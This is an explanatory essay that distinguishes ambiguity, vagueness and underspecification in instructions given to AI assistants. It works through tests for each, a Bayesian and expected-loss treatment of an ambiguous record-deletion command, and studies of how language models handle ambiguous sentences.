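# Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification in instructions to AI systems

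## Three ways an instruction can leave its reader uncertain

Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification are features of ordinary language that can leave someone who receives an instruction unsure what to do. People have always had to cope with them when they take orders from one another. AI systems now have to cope with them too, because their users mostly write to them in ordinary sentences. Suppose a user types this to an AI assistant that can search the web and make reservations:

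> Book a quiet restaurant near the bank for the team dinner on Friday.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a quiet restaurant near the bank. "Bank" is ambiguous because it can mean the edge of a river or a place that keeps money, and the assistant has to work out which one the user means. "Quiet" and "near" are vague. Their meanings are clear enough but have no sharp boundaries, and nobody can say exactly at what noise level a restaurant stops being quiet. The request is also underspecified because it leaves out the number of guests, the time and the budget, which the assistant can't learn by working out what "bank" means.

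### Ambiguity

An expression is ambiguous if it has two or more separate meanings. A sentence is ambiguous if it has two or more grammatical structures, or if a word in it could refer to more than one thing. Each possible meaning is called a *reading*, and whoever carries out the instruction has to choose one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives examples from all these sources. "Bat" is ambiguous as a word. "Superfluous hair remover" is ambiguous in structure, since it could mean a remover of superfluous hair or a hair remover that nobody needs. In "everyone loves his mother", the pronoun can refer to each person in turn or to one particular man. The dinner instruction is also structurally ambiguous. "On Friday" probably goes with "dinner", but if it goes with "book", the user wants the assistant to make the reservation on Friday for a dinner on some other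 day.

Most people would never notice that alternative, and this is typical. Bunt (2008), in *Semantic Underspecification*, cites an estimate that a Dutch sentence of average length, about 12 words, has some two million possible readings, counting only the meanings of its words and the ways quantifiers such as "every" and "a" can combine. Context rules out nearly all of them. "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds" could mean that the same person has all the accidents, but nobody takes it that way. Ambiguity in the grammarian's sense is therefore everywhere and mostly harmless. It becomes a practical problem when context leaves more than one plausible reading, as it might for "bank" in a town with some restaurants along the river and others near the user's bank.

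### Vagueness

A term is vague if its meaning has no sharp boundary, so that it has *borderline cases*, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply even when all the facts are known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses the example of a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She may settle some of her doubt by calculating his body mass index and then consulting a weight-for-height chart. The boy is a borderline case in the strict sense only if no possible inquiry would settle the question. Similarly, an assistant could find out that a dining room reaches 68 decibels on a Friday evening and still not know whether the room is quiet. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in a dictionary entry of 1902, attributed this uncertainty to the speaker's habits of language rather than to the hearer's ignorance.

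The classic demonstration is the paradox of the heap, or sorites paradox, which historians usually credit to the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the fourth century BC. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science presents it as three judgments, each of which seems true:

1. Ten thousand grains make a heap.
2. One grain more or less never changes whether something is a heap.
3. One grain is not a heap.

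These statements contradict one another. If we remove the grains one at a time, statement 2 implies that a heap remains at every step, down to the last grain. The same problem arises with "quiet". A dining room at 45 decibels is quiet, and a tenth of a decibel more can hardly matter, but 550 such steps lead to 100 decibels, which nobody would call quiet.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a word vague. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), most attribute vagueness to the word's meaning, which leaves a range of cases where there is no fact about whether the word applies. Others, the epistemicists, hold that vague words have sharp boundaries we cannot discover, so there is a grain that turns a non-heap into a heap. The dispute changes little for someone trying to book a table, because neither view gives them a boundary they can use.

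To apply a vague term like "near", the assistant has to decide where it stops applying. "Near" can be read as "closer than some distance *t*", where *t* is a *threshold* left open. Fixing the threshold for the purpose at hand is a *sharpening* of the term (philosophers say "precisification"). Some words need more than a number. "Quiet" might concern the music, the other diners or the traffic outside, and the Open Encyclopedia counts selecting and weighting such features as part of vagueness too. Adding a comparison, as in "near, for people on foot", narrows the term but still leaves borderline cases.

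The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity, since one vague expression corresponds to many precise ones. It also notes that the precise readings of a vague word like "tall" are closely related, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm", whereas the baseball and animal meanings of "bat" are unrelated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ambiguity distinguishes the two on other grounds, because both meanings of "bat" are definitely meanings of the word, while the precise versions of a vague word are only acceptable ways of making it more precise.

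The most useful argument for distinguishing ambiguity from vagueness is that a speaker can resolve only ambiguity by saying what they meant. A speaker who says "child" can declare which of its senses they intended, and this is ordinary literal usage. But they cannot make the word literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it, because that is not one of the word's existing meanings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness. A user asked "Which bank did you mean?" already knows the answer, but one asked "How many decibels did you mean by quiet?" probably has no answer yet, and would be making a decision on the spot by replying "under 65."

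Choosing the wrong sense of an ambiguous word also usually matters more than misplacing the threshold of a vague one. Gomez Alvarez, in *Ambiguity*, observes that the meaning of "I went to the bank" changes drastically with the sense of "bank", while "my cousin is tall" means much the same wherever one sets the threshold. Choosing the wrong bank could put the whole team on the wrong side of town, but a noise threshold of 66 decibels instead of 65 will most likely lead to the same table.

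### Underspecification and generality

An instruction is underspecified if it leaves out something that must be settled before the task can be done. Somebody has to supply the missing content, whereas an ambiguous instruction requires choosing between possible meanings and a vague one requires deciding where a term stops applying.

Underspecification is closely related to *generality*, which is easy to confuse with vagueness. A term is general if it has one clear meaning that covers several kinds of case. "Aunt" covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister, but it isn't ambiguous between them because it simply means a parent's sister. A general term can also have precise limits. Gomez Alvarez compares "I am in my twenties" with "I am approaching 30". The first fits ten different ages and is either true or false of any given age, while the second has no such clear range.

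Every description is general in some respect, and this is mostly convenient. A girl who asks for a toy rather than clothes narrows down the acceptable presents without having to pick one, and she can still be surprised.

A general instruction leaves a gap when the task requires a detail it omits. Bunt's example is an instruction to paint a window frame green. "Green" covers light green and dark green, which is fine for many purposes. But if the painters are using both on the same house, they cannot proceed until somebody says which, and a shopkeeper selling the paint will need a more exact shade. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ambiguity notes that "I ordered filet mignon" leaves open whether the meat should arrive cooked or raw. A customer will be annoyed to get it raw in a restaurant but happy to get it that way at a butcher's shop.

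So whether an instruction is underspecified depends on the task as well as the words. The dinner instruction is general about both the number of guests and the colour of the tablecloths, but only the number of guests is needed to make the reservation. Underspecification is roughly generality that leaves out something the task requires, though some gaps do not come from the choice of a broad term. Bunt lists imprecision separately from missing information, which includes interrupted speech and words the listener does not know.

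How much the task needs the missing detail is a matter of degree. *LHAW* (2026), a study of AI agents on long tasks, calls a request underspecified only when it cannot be solved without the missing information. The number of guests probably meets that standard, but the type of cuisine does not, since the assistant can pick one. Still, the assistant has to choose a restaurant, and therefore a cuisine, which is a reason to use the wider definition.

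Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026) point out in *Position* that speakers also leave things out for different reasons. The user may have a definite budget in mind and expect the assistant to know it. The user may trust the assistant to pick a sensible hour (*delegation*) or may not care which hour it picks (*indifference*). If nobody supplies a value, the assistant or the booking site will use a *default*, such as a table for two.

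The border between vagueness and underspecification is less settled than the border between either of them and ambiguity. If "near" means "closer than *t*", one could say that the user has left out *t*. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) studies this border with a measure it calls softness, which is how diverse the valid interpretations of a description are. Typical cases do differ, though. "Quiet" already rules out a nightclub and rules in an empty tea room before anyone names a number, and any more precise definition has to preserve those judgments. The instruction contains no word that limits the budget in this way.

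Language models may also process ambiguity and generality differently. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) trained small models from scratch on recipes and children's stories in which they had replaced pairs of words with single invented words. "Structalade" was ambiguous because it stood for two unrelated words, "structure" and "marmelade", while "papango" was general because it stood for two fruits, "mango" and "papaya". The researchers then compared the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, on sentences with only the invented word and on matching sentences that also contained one of the original words to show which was meant. Adding the original word moved the activations in the middle layers towards the intended meaning when the invented word was ambiguous, but hardly moved them when it was general.

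Regneri and colleagues suggest that a model may always have to resolve an ambiguity but can process a general word without narrowing its meaning. They also offer a less interesting explanation, that mangoes and papayas are so alike that a shift would be hard to detect. The models were tiny by current standards, so this is only weak evidence.

### One word with all three

A single word can have all three problems at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness gives the example of "child". The word is ambiguous because it can mean either "offspring" or "immature offspring". In the second sense it is vague, because there is no exact day on which a person stops being a child. It is also general, because it covers both boys and girls.

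The instruction "Buy a present for Eva's child" can leave its reader uncertain in all three ways. "Child" is ambiguous because it can mean offspring of any age, which could include Eva's forty-year-old son, or only immature offspring. The second meaning is vague, since a seventeen-year-old may be a borderline case. Even when it is clear who the child is, the instruction is underspecified because it doesn't give the child's age or interests, and it is hard to buy a good present without them.

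Ambiguity has to be resolved before vagueness, because a word is vague only in a particular sense. An assistant cannot sensibly decide how far "near the bank" extends before it knows whether the bank is a building or a riverside. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, find both problems in "harmful", an important word in rules for AI systems. It can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Even when it is known to mean emotional harm, it is often unclear whether a particular case qualifies.

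### The same words in other fields

Few people outside philosophy and linguistics distinguish between ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification. People who complain of vague instructions usually mean that details are missing. When diplomats call American policy on Taiwan "strategic ambiguity", they mean that the United States declines to be specific. Scholars have not done much better. The linguistics article *Fuzziness-vagueness-generality-ambiguity* (1998) found "considerable confusion" among the four terms in its title.

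Some cognitive linguists use "vagueness" for what philosophers call generality. Geeraerts, in *Sense individuation*, describes "neighbour" as vague about gender. Someone might wonder whether the neighbour is a man or a woman, but would not ask which *sense* of "neighbour" the speaker meant. Geeraerts treats fuzzy boundaries, such as the one between red and orange, as a separate phenomenon, and warns of "terminological pitfalls" because other writers call that vagueness too. Bunt classes the green window frame as a case of vagueness but, in the same passage, calls the instruction to the painters ambiguous. Gur-Arieh and colleagues carefully distinguish ambiguity from vagueness, then use "ambiguity" to cover both.

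"Underspecification" has the most senses of the three terms. In computational semantics, which studies how computers can represent meaning, it is a technique for handling ambiguity. *Semantic underspecification* (Egg, 2009) defines it as deliberately leaving information out of a description so that one representation covers several readings. For example, "Every woman loves a man" can mean that each woman loves some man or other, or that they all love the same one. An underspecified representation leaves both readings open, so the computer does not have to write out every reading of every sentence.

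Underspecification has another meaning in machine learning. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. These models can behave very differently in real use, even when they differ only in the random seed used in training. This kind of underspecification leaves the trained model's behaviour open and does not involve a user's instruction.

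Benchmarks for AI systems add further labels, so a study's examples are a safer guide to what it covers than its title. Regneri and colleagues, for instance, use "underspecification" to mean generality. Their result concerns words like "fruit", not how a model handles a missing detail such as the number of guests.

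## Telling the three apart

An instruction isn't necessarily ambiguous just because you can think of two ways to carry it out. "She wore a sweater" fits a white sweater and a coloured one, but that doesn't give "sweater" two meanings. Zwicky and Sadock (1975), in *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them*, complained that philosophers and even linguists keep making this mistake. They also warned that a sentence isn't shown to be ambiguous just because an added word makes it more specific. Adding "white" settles the colour, but an added word can do this either by choosing between two existing meanings or by supplying a missing fact. A language model can list interpretations of almost any request, so it needs other evidence to show that a request is ambiguous.

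### Tests for ambiguity

The *identity test* adds a second clause that omits the word being tested. "John saw her duck, and so did Bill" can mean that both men saw her lower her head, or that both saw her bird. It cannot mean that John saw the bird and Bill saw the movement, except as a joke. English speakers can omit a repeated phrase only if it would have the same sense both times, so the lack of a mixed reading is evidence that "duck" has two senses. The linguist Paul Kroeger, in LibreTexts' *Lexical ambiguity*, gives the contrasting example "John is my cousin, and so is Mary", which is ordinary even though one cousin is male and the other female, because "cousin" has a single sense that covers both.

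The test's second clause has to be shortened, because a word that appears twice can have a different sense each time. Zwicky and Sadock imagine Stan, who likes to imitate animals, and Ollie, who has a weak heart and a terror of frogs. With that background, "Stan croaked, and then Ollie croaked" can mean that Stan imitated a frog and Ollie then died. Repeating the word is also a way to check the test. If the mixed interpretation is just as bad when the word appears twice, the cause is probably something other than the word's senses.

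The *contradiction test* affirms and denies the same word of the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ambiguity compares "That bank isn't a bank" with "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt". The first is awkward but could be true of a riverside. The second is a contradiction, and explaining that she is an aunt on the mother's side does not change that. Kroeger gives a more natural example of a word that passes the test, in which an elderly mother says of her grown family, "They are not children any more, but they are still my children."

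Another test is to use a word once in two senses and see whether the sentence sounds like a joke, an effect called *zeugma*. "The colours and the feathers are light" sounds odd because "light" means "not dark" for colours and "not heavy" for feathers. "Toronto and numbers exist" sounds fine to most people, which suggests that "exist" has one sense. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle disagreed. He thought that saying minds and bodies both exist was as poor a joke as saying that the tide, hopes and the average age of death are all rising. Other philosophers have scorned his judgment, but they too rely only on how such sentences sound to them.

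If a word passes these tests, the speaker normally meant only one of its senses. Poesio, in *Semantic Ambiguity and Perceived Ambiguity*, warns against treating an ambiguous sentence as if it meant "either this or that". Someone who says "They saw her duck" has one particular meaning in mind, the bird or the movement. "Aunt", however, applies to the sister of either parent. An assistant that treated "bank" like "aunt" would count a riverside table as a success when the user wanted one near the cash machine.

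### A test for borderline cases

A word that fails all these tests has one meaning, but that meaning may still be vague. The way to check is to pick a case between those the word clearly applies to and those it clearly doesn't, and imagine learning every relevant fact about it. If it is still unclear whether the word applies, the word is vague.

A word is vague if, in some cases, no further knowledge would settle whether it applies. Kroeger quotes an example from Brendan Gillon that uses Canadian populations from 1991. Montreal, with just over a million people, was a city, and Kingsville, Ontario, with 5,716, was not. Red Deer had 58,145 and Moose Jaw 33,593, and learning more about either place would not settle whether to call it a city. "Cousin" is not vague in this way, because a family tree would show whether two people are cousins. "Noonish" is vague, but "within ten minutes of noon"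 is not, because knowing the exact time settles whether it applies.

The comparison group has to stay the same, because a change of standard can look like a borderline case. A man may be tall for a gymnastics club but not for a basketball team. Even among professional basketball players, there is still no exact height at which "tall" begins to apply.

It can also help to ask whether learning more about what a word means or covers should make someone less confident in a claim that uses it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness, someone who believes that all bachelors are men has no reason to doubt it on learning that "bachelor" can also mean a male seal, which is a case of ambiguity, but someone who has called a ferry seaworthy should become less confident on learning that the ferry is a borderline case, which is a case of vagueness. Generality resembles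 vagueness in this respect. For example, a South African girl who says that no elephant can be domesticated should become less confident when she hears that Asia has another species.

### The reply to a clarifying question

A speaker who uses an ambiguous expression can usually report what they meant, so the answer they would give to a clarifying question is another kind of evidence. MacFarlane (2020), in *Indeterminacy as Indecision*, imagines a chemist who tells an assistant to clean "this test tube" without indicating which one. The assistant asks which one she meant, and she has complete authority over the answer. If she replied that she had no idea which tube she was referring to, but that it was an interesting question, we would think something had gone badly wrong.

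A speaker who uses a vague word often has no more precise meaning to give when asked. Suppose someone says that some schoolchildren are tall, and we ask whether that means tall for this class, this school or this city. MacFarlane expects the speaker to admit that they had none of these in mind. Even a definite answer may be something the speaker decided only on hearing the question, though there was nothing wrong with the original remark.

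This fits the Stanford entry's point that a speaker can literally resolve an ambiguity but not a borderline case. If a user answers that "quiet" means "under 65 decibels", the figure is a more or less sensible place to draw the line, but the word's meaning doesn't make it true or false. The entry suggests judging such choices by how simple and useful they are and how well they preserve clear cases.

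Some philosophers give speakers more freedom than this. *Vagueness & Discourse Dynamics* holds that a competent speaker who is asked whether a borderline bottle is expensive may say yes, say no or decline to answer. The Stanford entry objects that this would make the choice like the one between the spellings "judgment" and "judgement", when learning that a case is borderline shakes people's beliefs in a way that learning of another acceptable spelling does not. An assistant doesn't need to settle this dispute, because on either view it should follow the user's figure of 65 decibels. The user is entitled to decide what sort of dinner to have, but the figure is not evidence of what "quiet" meant all along.

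When the speaker has left something out, a question about it can get several kinds of reply. If asked about the budget, the user may report a figure that the finance department set last week. If asked about the hour, they may have to decide, or they may not care. MacFarlane discusses a similar case from Ray Buchanan, in which Chet says "Every beer is in the bucket". If pressed, Chet might accept that he meant every beer they had bought, every beer for the guests or every beer in the apartment, but there is no reason to think he had that particular meaning in mind when he spoke.

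Both an ambiguity and an omission can therefore lead to a report. We can tell them apart by where the answer comes from. "The one by the river" selects a meaning that "bank" already had, while "eight of us" adds a fact that no word in the instruction could have meant.

When asked about a vague word, a speaker may also report what she already had in mind. MacFarlane borrows an example from Keith DeRose in which a film director asks for "something tall" on the left of the shot and, when questioned, explains that she wants something about 14 to 16 feet high. "Tall" is still vague, but she had a height in mind and didn't state it. The reply test is about the speaker's state of mind, while the linguists' tests are about the words. When they give different results, the assistant should usually go by what the speaker had in mind and, in this case, fetch something of the right height, such as a streetlight.

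### The dinner instruction, part by part

In the earlier example, "Book a quiet restaurant near the bank for the team dinner on Friday", the word "bank" is ambiguous, because "The hotel is near a bank, and so is the museum" cannot mean that the hotel is near a riverbank and the museum is near a financial bank. The test also detects ambiguity in sentence structure. "Ana booked a table for dinner on Friday, and so did Ben" cannot mean that Ana's dinner is on Friday while Ben made his booking on Friday, so "on Friday" is ambiguous too. Only "bank" is likely to need attention in the original instruction, because context settles whether "on Friday" refers to the dinner or the booking.

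"Quiet" gives a different result. "The library is quiet, and so is the steakhouse" is acceptable even if the steakhouse is much noisier. Kroeger gives a similar example with "tall", "That three-year-old is quite tall, but then so is his father." A dining room at 68 decibels may still be a doubtful case after the assistant has measured it, so "quiet" is vague. "Near" is vague for the same reason.

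No word in the instruction stands for the number of guests, so the linguists' tests have to be applied to the whole phrase. "Ana booked a restaurant for a team dinner, and so did Ben" is fine even if Ana's team has four members and Ben's has thirty. The phrase is therefore general about numbers, but a restaurant won't take the booking without one. Norvig notes in *Dimensions of Ambiguity* that "I'll do it tomorrow" leaves open whether the speaker will do it in the morning or the afternoon, without having a separate meaning for each. "Dinner on Friday" leaves the hour open in the same way.

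The order of the tests matters, because the answer to one can change the next. A workable procedure is:

1. Look for words, structures and pronouns with more than one plausible reading in the context, and check them with the identity or contradiction test. Settle the reading before going on.
2. For each remaining term, ask whether any of the actual candidates would still be doubtful if all the facts were known. If so, the term needs a boundary. If a phone call to the restaurant would end the doubt, the assistant lacks information about the restaurant and the instruction is not at fault.
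3. List what the task requires, such as the fields on the booking form, and cross off everything that the instruction and context already settle. Whatever remains is missing.
4. For each open point, imagine the speaker's reply. Would they report something, make a decision or say that they don't mind?

An imagined reply is weaker evidence than a real one, but it can at least keep the assistant from asking what a user intended when they had no particular intention.

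### Where the tests give way

The tests work best on words like "bank", whose senses are unrelated. They are much less reliable when one sense includes another, as with "dog", which can mean any canine or only a male one. Zwicky and Sadock point out that the identity test can never detect this kind of ambiguity. The test looks for a combination of senses that the sentence can't express, but "I saw a dog, and so did Harold" is true in the wider sense even if I saw a male and Harold saw a female. The contradiction test does better, since "That's a dog, but it isn't a dog" makes sense when said of a female. However, the Stanford entry on ambiguity warns that people find it hard to hear an ambiguity when the meanings overlap so much.

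Requests often contain words like this. "Drink" can mean any beverage or an alcoholic one. Gillon imagines a man, Ferrell, who avoids alcohol for medical reasons and has a glass of water before bed every night. One acquaintance can truthfully say that Ferrell has a drink every night, and another can truthfully deny it. An assistant told to order drinks for the team faces the same ambiguity, and the identity test would not reveal it.

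Jokes are no more dependable as a sign of ambiguity when a word's senses are related. The Stanford entry notes that "Judy's dissertation is thought provoking and yellowed with age" sounds odd, but that most of the oddness goes if we write "still thought provoking although yellowed with age". "Quiet" also has related senses, since a quiet restaurant may have little noise or few customers. "The library and the housing market are both quiet" is perhaps slightly odd. In these cases the oddness is a matter of degree, and someone still has to decide how much of it indicates ambiguity.

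Tests can give conflicting results for general terms with familiar subtypes. "Maria ordered filet mignon, and so did Tom" can be true if Maria was in a restaurant and Tom was at the butcher's, so by the identity test "filet mignon" is general between cooked and raw. But Maria could say exactly which she meant, and that reply alone might suggest the phrase was ambiguous. It is better to treat whether the meat is cooked as a missing detail that the setting supplies.

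The philosopher Saul Kripke suggested testing for ambiguity by looking at other languages, which should have unrelated words for unrelated senses. But languages also use different words to divide up a single general meaning. Croatian has one word for a father's brother and another for a mother's brother, Mandarin has at least five words for "uncle", and the Mayan language Tzeltal reportedly has twenty-five for "carry". These distinctions don't make the English word "uncle" ambiguous. However, a system translating "my uncle" into Mandarin needs information about which kind of uncle he is, so the phrase is underspecified for translation even though it is complete for an English reader.

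Vague terms can look ambiguous when they depend on several things at once. In 1929 the Chrysler Building was the tallest in the world only if its spire counted, so there were two ways to measure height, with no obvious continuum between them. Similarly, calling a restaurant "quiet" may describe the music or the other diners. Even "tall" can appear to pass the tests for ambiguity if the standard of comparison shifts. "James and Jane want to meet a tall man" sounds slightly wrong if James wants someone tall for a philosopher and Jane wants someone tall for a jockey. This is a reason to hold the comparison fixed when testing, rather than to give "tall" a separate meaning for every profession.

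### Is vagueness a kind of ambiguity?

These mixed cases make vagueness and ambiguity seem like the same thing at different scales. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity whose precise interpretations lie close together. Paul Égré, who wrote that entry in August 2026, thinks vagueness also comes partly from our limited ability to tell similar things apart.

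*Supervaluationism*, a theory of how vague sentences can be true or false, gives a similar account. On this theory, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose the acceptable upper limits for "quiet" run from 60 to 75 decibels. A room at 50 is quiet, a room at 80 is not, and "this room is quiet" is neither true nor false of a room at 68. But "this room is either quiet or not quiet" is true even at 68, because one half of it is true wherever the limit is set.

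The theory also offers a solution to the paradox of the heap. "A tenth of a decibel never makes the difference" is false because every sharpening sets a limit. But different sharpenings set different limits, so no particular tenth of a decibel is the one that matters. The philosophers Kit Fine and David Lewis, who developed this approach, compared vagueness to an extreme form of ambiguity, in which "child" could mean a human being at most one day old, or at most two days old, and so on through thousands of meanings.

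Critics have objected to the comparison. Michael Tye argued that an ambiguous sentence is not true merely because it would be true on each of its readings, since somebody has to choose a reading first. Ambiguous words can also change sense within a sentence, as in Lewis's own example, "Scrooge walked along the bank on his way to the bank". Vague words do not readily do this, and supervaluationism requires that they don't, because "quiet or not quiet" is guaranteed to be true only if both halves use the same limit. Some also find it evasive to say that there is a last quiet decibel level but deny that there is really a sharp boundary.

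David Braun and Theodore Sider make the related proposal that "Bill is tall" expresses a cloud of precise claims, such as that he is over 196 cm and that he is over 197 cm. MacFarlane accepts that speakers don't single out one of these claims, but argues that nobody has satisfactorily explained what it would be to assert or understand a whole cloud.

Kennedy, in *Ambiguity and Vagueness*, argues for distinguishing the two. He describes ambiguity as uncertainty about how one level of language maps onto another, such as which meaning or structure goes with a string of words. Somebody puzzled by "near the bank", for example, may understand both senses of "bank" but not know which one is meant. Vagueness is uncertainty about the meaning of a particular term, as when somebody knows which word "quiet" is but is unsure exactly what it means. Kennedy argues that the two also have different causes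 and call for different tools.

The German semanticist Manfred Pinkal, as Poesio describes him, takes a position in between. He groups ambiguity and vagueness together because both leave a sentence open to being made precise in different ways. We call an expression ambiguous if we perceive the possibilities as separate, and vague if we perceive them as a continuum. Pinkal doesn't expect every word to belong permanently to one category. This seems right for "quiet", which we might perceive as a choice between music and conversation one evening and as a range of noise levels the next.

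Much of this dispute is about how broadly to use the word "ambiguity". Égré and Kennedy can agree that the possible meanings of "bank" are far apart and those of "quiet" are close together, which is most of what an assistant needs from either of them. How the word is classified matters less than how far apart the possibilities are and whether the speaker already has one in mind. Even someone who treats every unclear instruction as uncertainty about what the user wants would need to ask both questions.

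Telling the three apart can also help an assistant ask the user a better question. MacFarlane discusses Jeffrey King's example of a couple planning a wedding in California who say, "Let's go with a local firm." They might mean local to the town, the county or some larger area, and may never have thought about it. The possibilities are few and distinct, as they are with an ambiguous word, but if the couple haven't thought about it, they have no earlier choice to report. An assistant that asks "What did you mean by 'local'?" invites them to invent one. It would be better to ask "Would a firm from the next county be all right?", which they can decide now.

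## Choosing among separate readings

When an instruction has several plausible readings, the speaker usually meant one of them, and the assistant has to act without being certain which. A sensible approach is to list the readings, estimate from the context how likely each one is, and consider how much harm acting on each would do if it were wrong. The assistant can then choose one reading, satisfy several at once, or postpone the choice. The most likely reading is often, but not always, the best one to act on.

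### Where the readings of a command come from

A single word can give a command opposite meanings in different countries. In Britain, "Table the budget proposal" means to put the proposal up for discussion, while in the United States it means to postpone it. An assistant that prepares agendas for an international company would need to know which office the message came from.

*Scope ambiguity* concerns how far a word such as "every", "a" or "not" reaches. "Don't email every customer" could forbid emailing any customer, or it could allow emailing some but not all. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) gives the example "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area." This could mean that each rover can avoid all hazardous areas, or that there is one particular hazardous area that every rover can avoid. A rover built to satisfy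 only the second reading might still enter a different hazardous area.

*Attachment ambiguity* concerns which part of a sentence a phrase belongs to. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) gives the example "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, the queries for these two readings can differ by just one pair of brackets. SQL combines "and" before "or", so the query without brackets returns horror films of any budget.

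*Reference ambiguity* arises when a name, pronoun or description fits more than one thing. Poesio imagines a transport-planning system that receives the order "move the engine to Avon" after its user has discussed two engines.

An attachment ambiguity can do real damage in a command like this:

> Delete the old test and staging records.

Software teams use staging databases to try out a new version before release. If "old" applies to the whole phrase, the assistant should delete only the old records of both kinds (reading A). If it applies only to "test", the assistant should delete the old test records and all the staging records, including this morning's (reading B). *LaViSA* (2026), a benchmark of structurally ambiguous sentences and pictures, calls this pattern "adjective scope". "Old" is also vague, but the assistant has to choose a reading first.

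### Listing the readings that matter

Most sentences have too many possible readings for anyone to list. The psychological experiments Poesio reviews suggest that people briefly consider several readings and then use context to discard most of them.

An assistant can keep its list short by including only readings that would lead it to do different things. If the staging database contains nothing recent, readings A and B delete the same records, so there is no need to choose between them. For database questions, Saparina and Lapata suggest running the candidate queries and dropping any that return the same result as another.

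Common sense rules out other readings. In *It Depends*, Ellinger and Groh (2025) gave five language models short conversations that mentioned two things, such as a helicopter and a drum, and then asked "Why can it fly?" Drums can't fly, and all five models handled at least 90% of such questions correctly. Other conversations had two possible answers, such as a helicopter and an owl, and a reply counted as correct if it covered both, hedged or asked which one the user meant. GPT-4o did this 81% of the time in English, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so less than 13% of the time. These models are old now, but it makes sense that ruling out an impossible reading should be easier than noticing that two possible ones remain.

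### How likely each reading is

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, shows how to combine the words with the context:

> P(reading | words, context) ∝ P(words | reading) × P(reading | context)

The left-hand side is the probability that the writer meant a particular reading, given their words and the context. On the right, P(reading | context) is how likely that reading was before considering the words, and P(words | reading) is how likely someone who meant it was to choose those words. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The assistant multiplies the two numbers for each reading, then divides each product by their sum so that the probabilities add up to one.

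Suppose the team shut down its staging server yesterday. Before seeing the message, the assistant might have thought there was a 95% chance that the user wanted all the staging records gone, as in reading B. The wording favours reading A, because someone who meant B could have avoided confusion by writing "the staging records and the old test records". Suppose 60% of people who meant A would have used the user's wording, but only 30% of people who meant B. Multiplying each reading's initial probability by these figures gives 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 for A and 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285 for B, so B has a probability of 0.285 / 0.315, or about 90%.

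The numbers are guesses, and the rule can't improve them. The rule also divides the probability only among the readings on the list, so if the assistant has overlooked the right one, the others will look likelier than they are. This version of the rule assumes that context affects the wording only by affecting what the user means. If this user writes everything in a hurry, the order of the words is weaker evidence than usual, and the assistant should move the 60% and the 30% closer together.

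### What a wrong choice costs

Before acting on reading B, the assistant should compare the harm from each possible mistake. If the user meant A, acting on B destroys recent records that somebody may need. If the user meant B, acting on A leaves some unwanted records in place, which the user can have deleted later. Suppose the harm is 100 for the first mistake and 2 for the second, in whatever units the user cares about.

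The *expected loss* of an action is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability:

| | User meant A (10%) | User meant B (90%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on A | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Act on B | 100 | 0 | 10 |

The rule of least expected loss is to take the action with the lowest figure in the last column, so the assistant should act on A even though the user probably did not mean A. With these losses, B is the better choice only if its probability exceeds about 98%.

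The harm from each mistake is even harder to estimate than the probabilities, but the assistant often doesn't need an exact figure. If B is 90% likely to be the intended reading, A is still the better choice as long as wrongly deleting the recent records is more than nine times as bad as wrongly keeping them, as most people who have lost a database would probably say it is.

Different circumstances can reverse the result, because the rule has no built-in preference for doing less. If the assistant can move the records to a folder from which the user can restore them, the loss from wrongly acting on B might be 5 instead of 100. B's expected loss then falls to 0.5, which makes it the better choice. Or suppose the staging records contain personal data that the company must erase by midnight. If leaving them in place would cause a loss of 50, acting on A has an expected loss of 45, and deleting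 everything is the more cautious option.

In this example the assistant can also postpone part of the choice. Every record to be deleted under A would also be deleted under B, so the assistant can safely start with the old records. It can leave the recent staging records until it learns more, since deleting them may be impossible to undo. It could look for a note about the server, for instance, or ask the user, though asking has drawbacks of its own.

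### How well language models list and choose readings

The procedure depends on noticing more than one reading, and language models have been poor at this. Liu, Wu and colleagues tested it in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) with AmbiEnt, a dataset of 1,645 sentence pairs, about a third of them ambiguous. The task is to say whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and in the ambiguous pairs the answer depends on the reading. For example, "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" may express a worry or break bad news, and it contradicts "The cat was not hit by a car" only if it breaks bad news.

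Liu and colleagues asked models to write out the different readings of a sentence. Human judges accepted 32% of GPT-4's attempts, compared with about 90% of the readings in the dataset, which linguistics students had written. GPT-4 also gave contradictory answers when given two readings of the same sentence. In 76% of cases, it agreed that the sentence might mean either one, that the sentence could only mean the first, and that the sentence could only mean the second.

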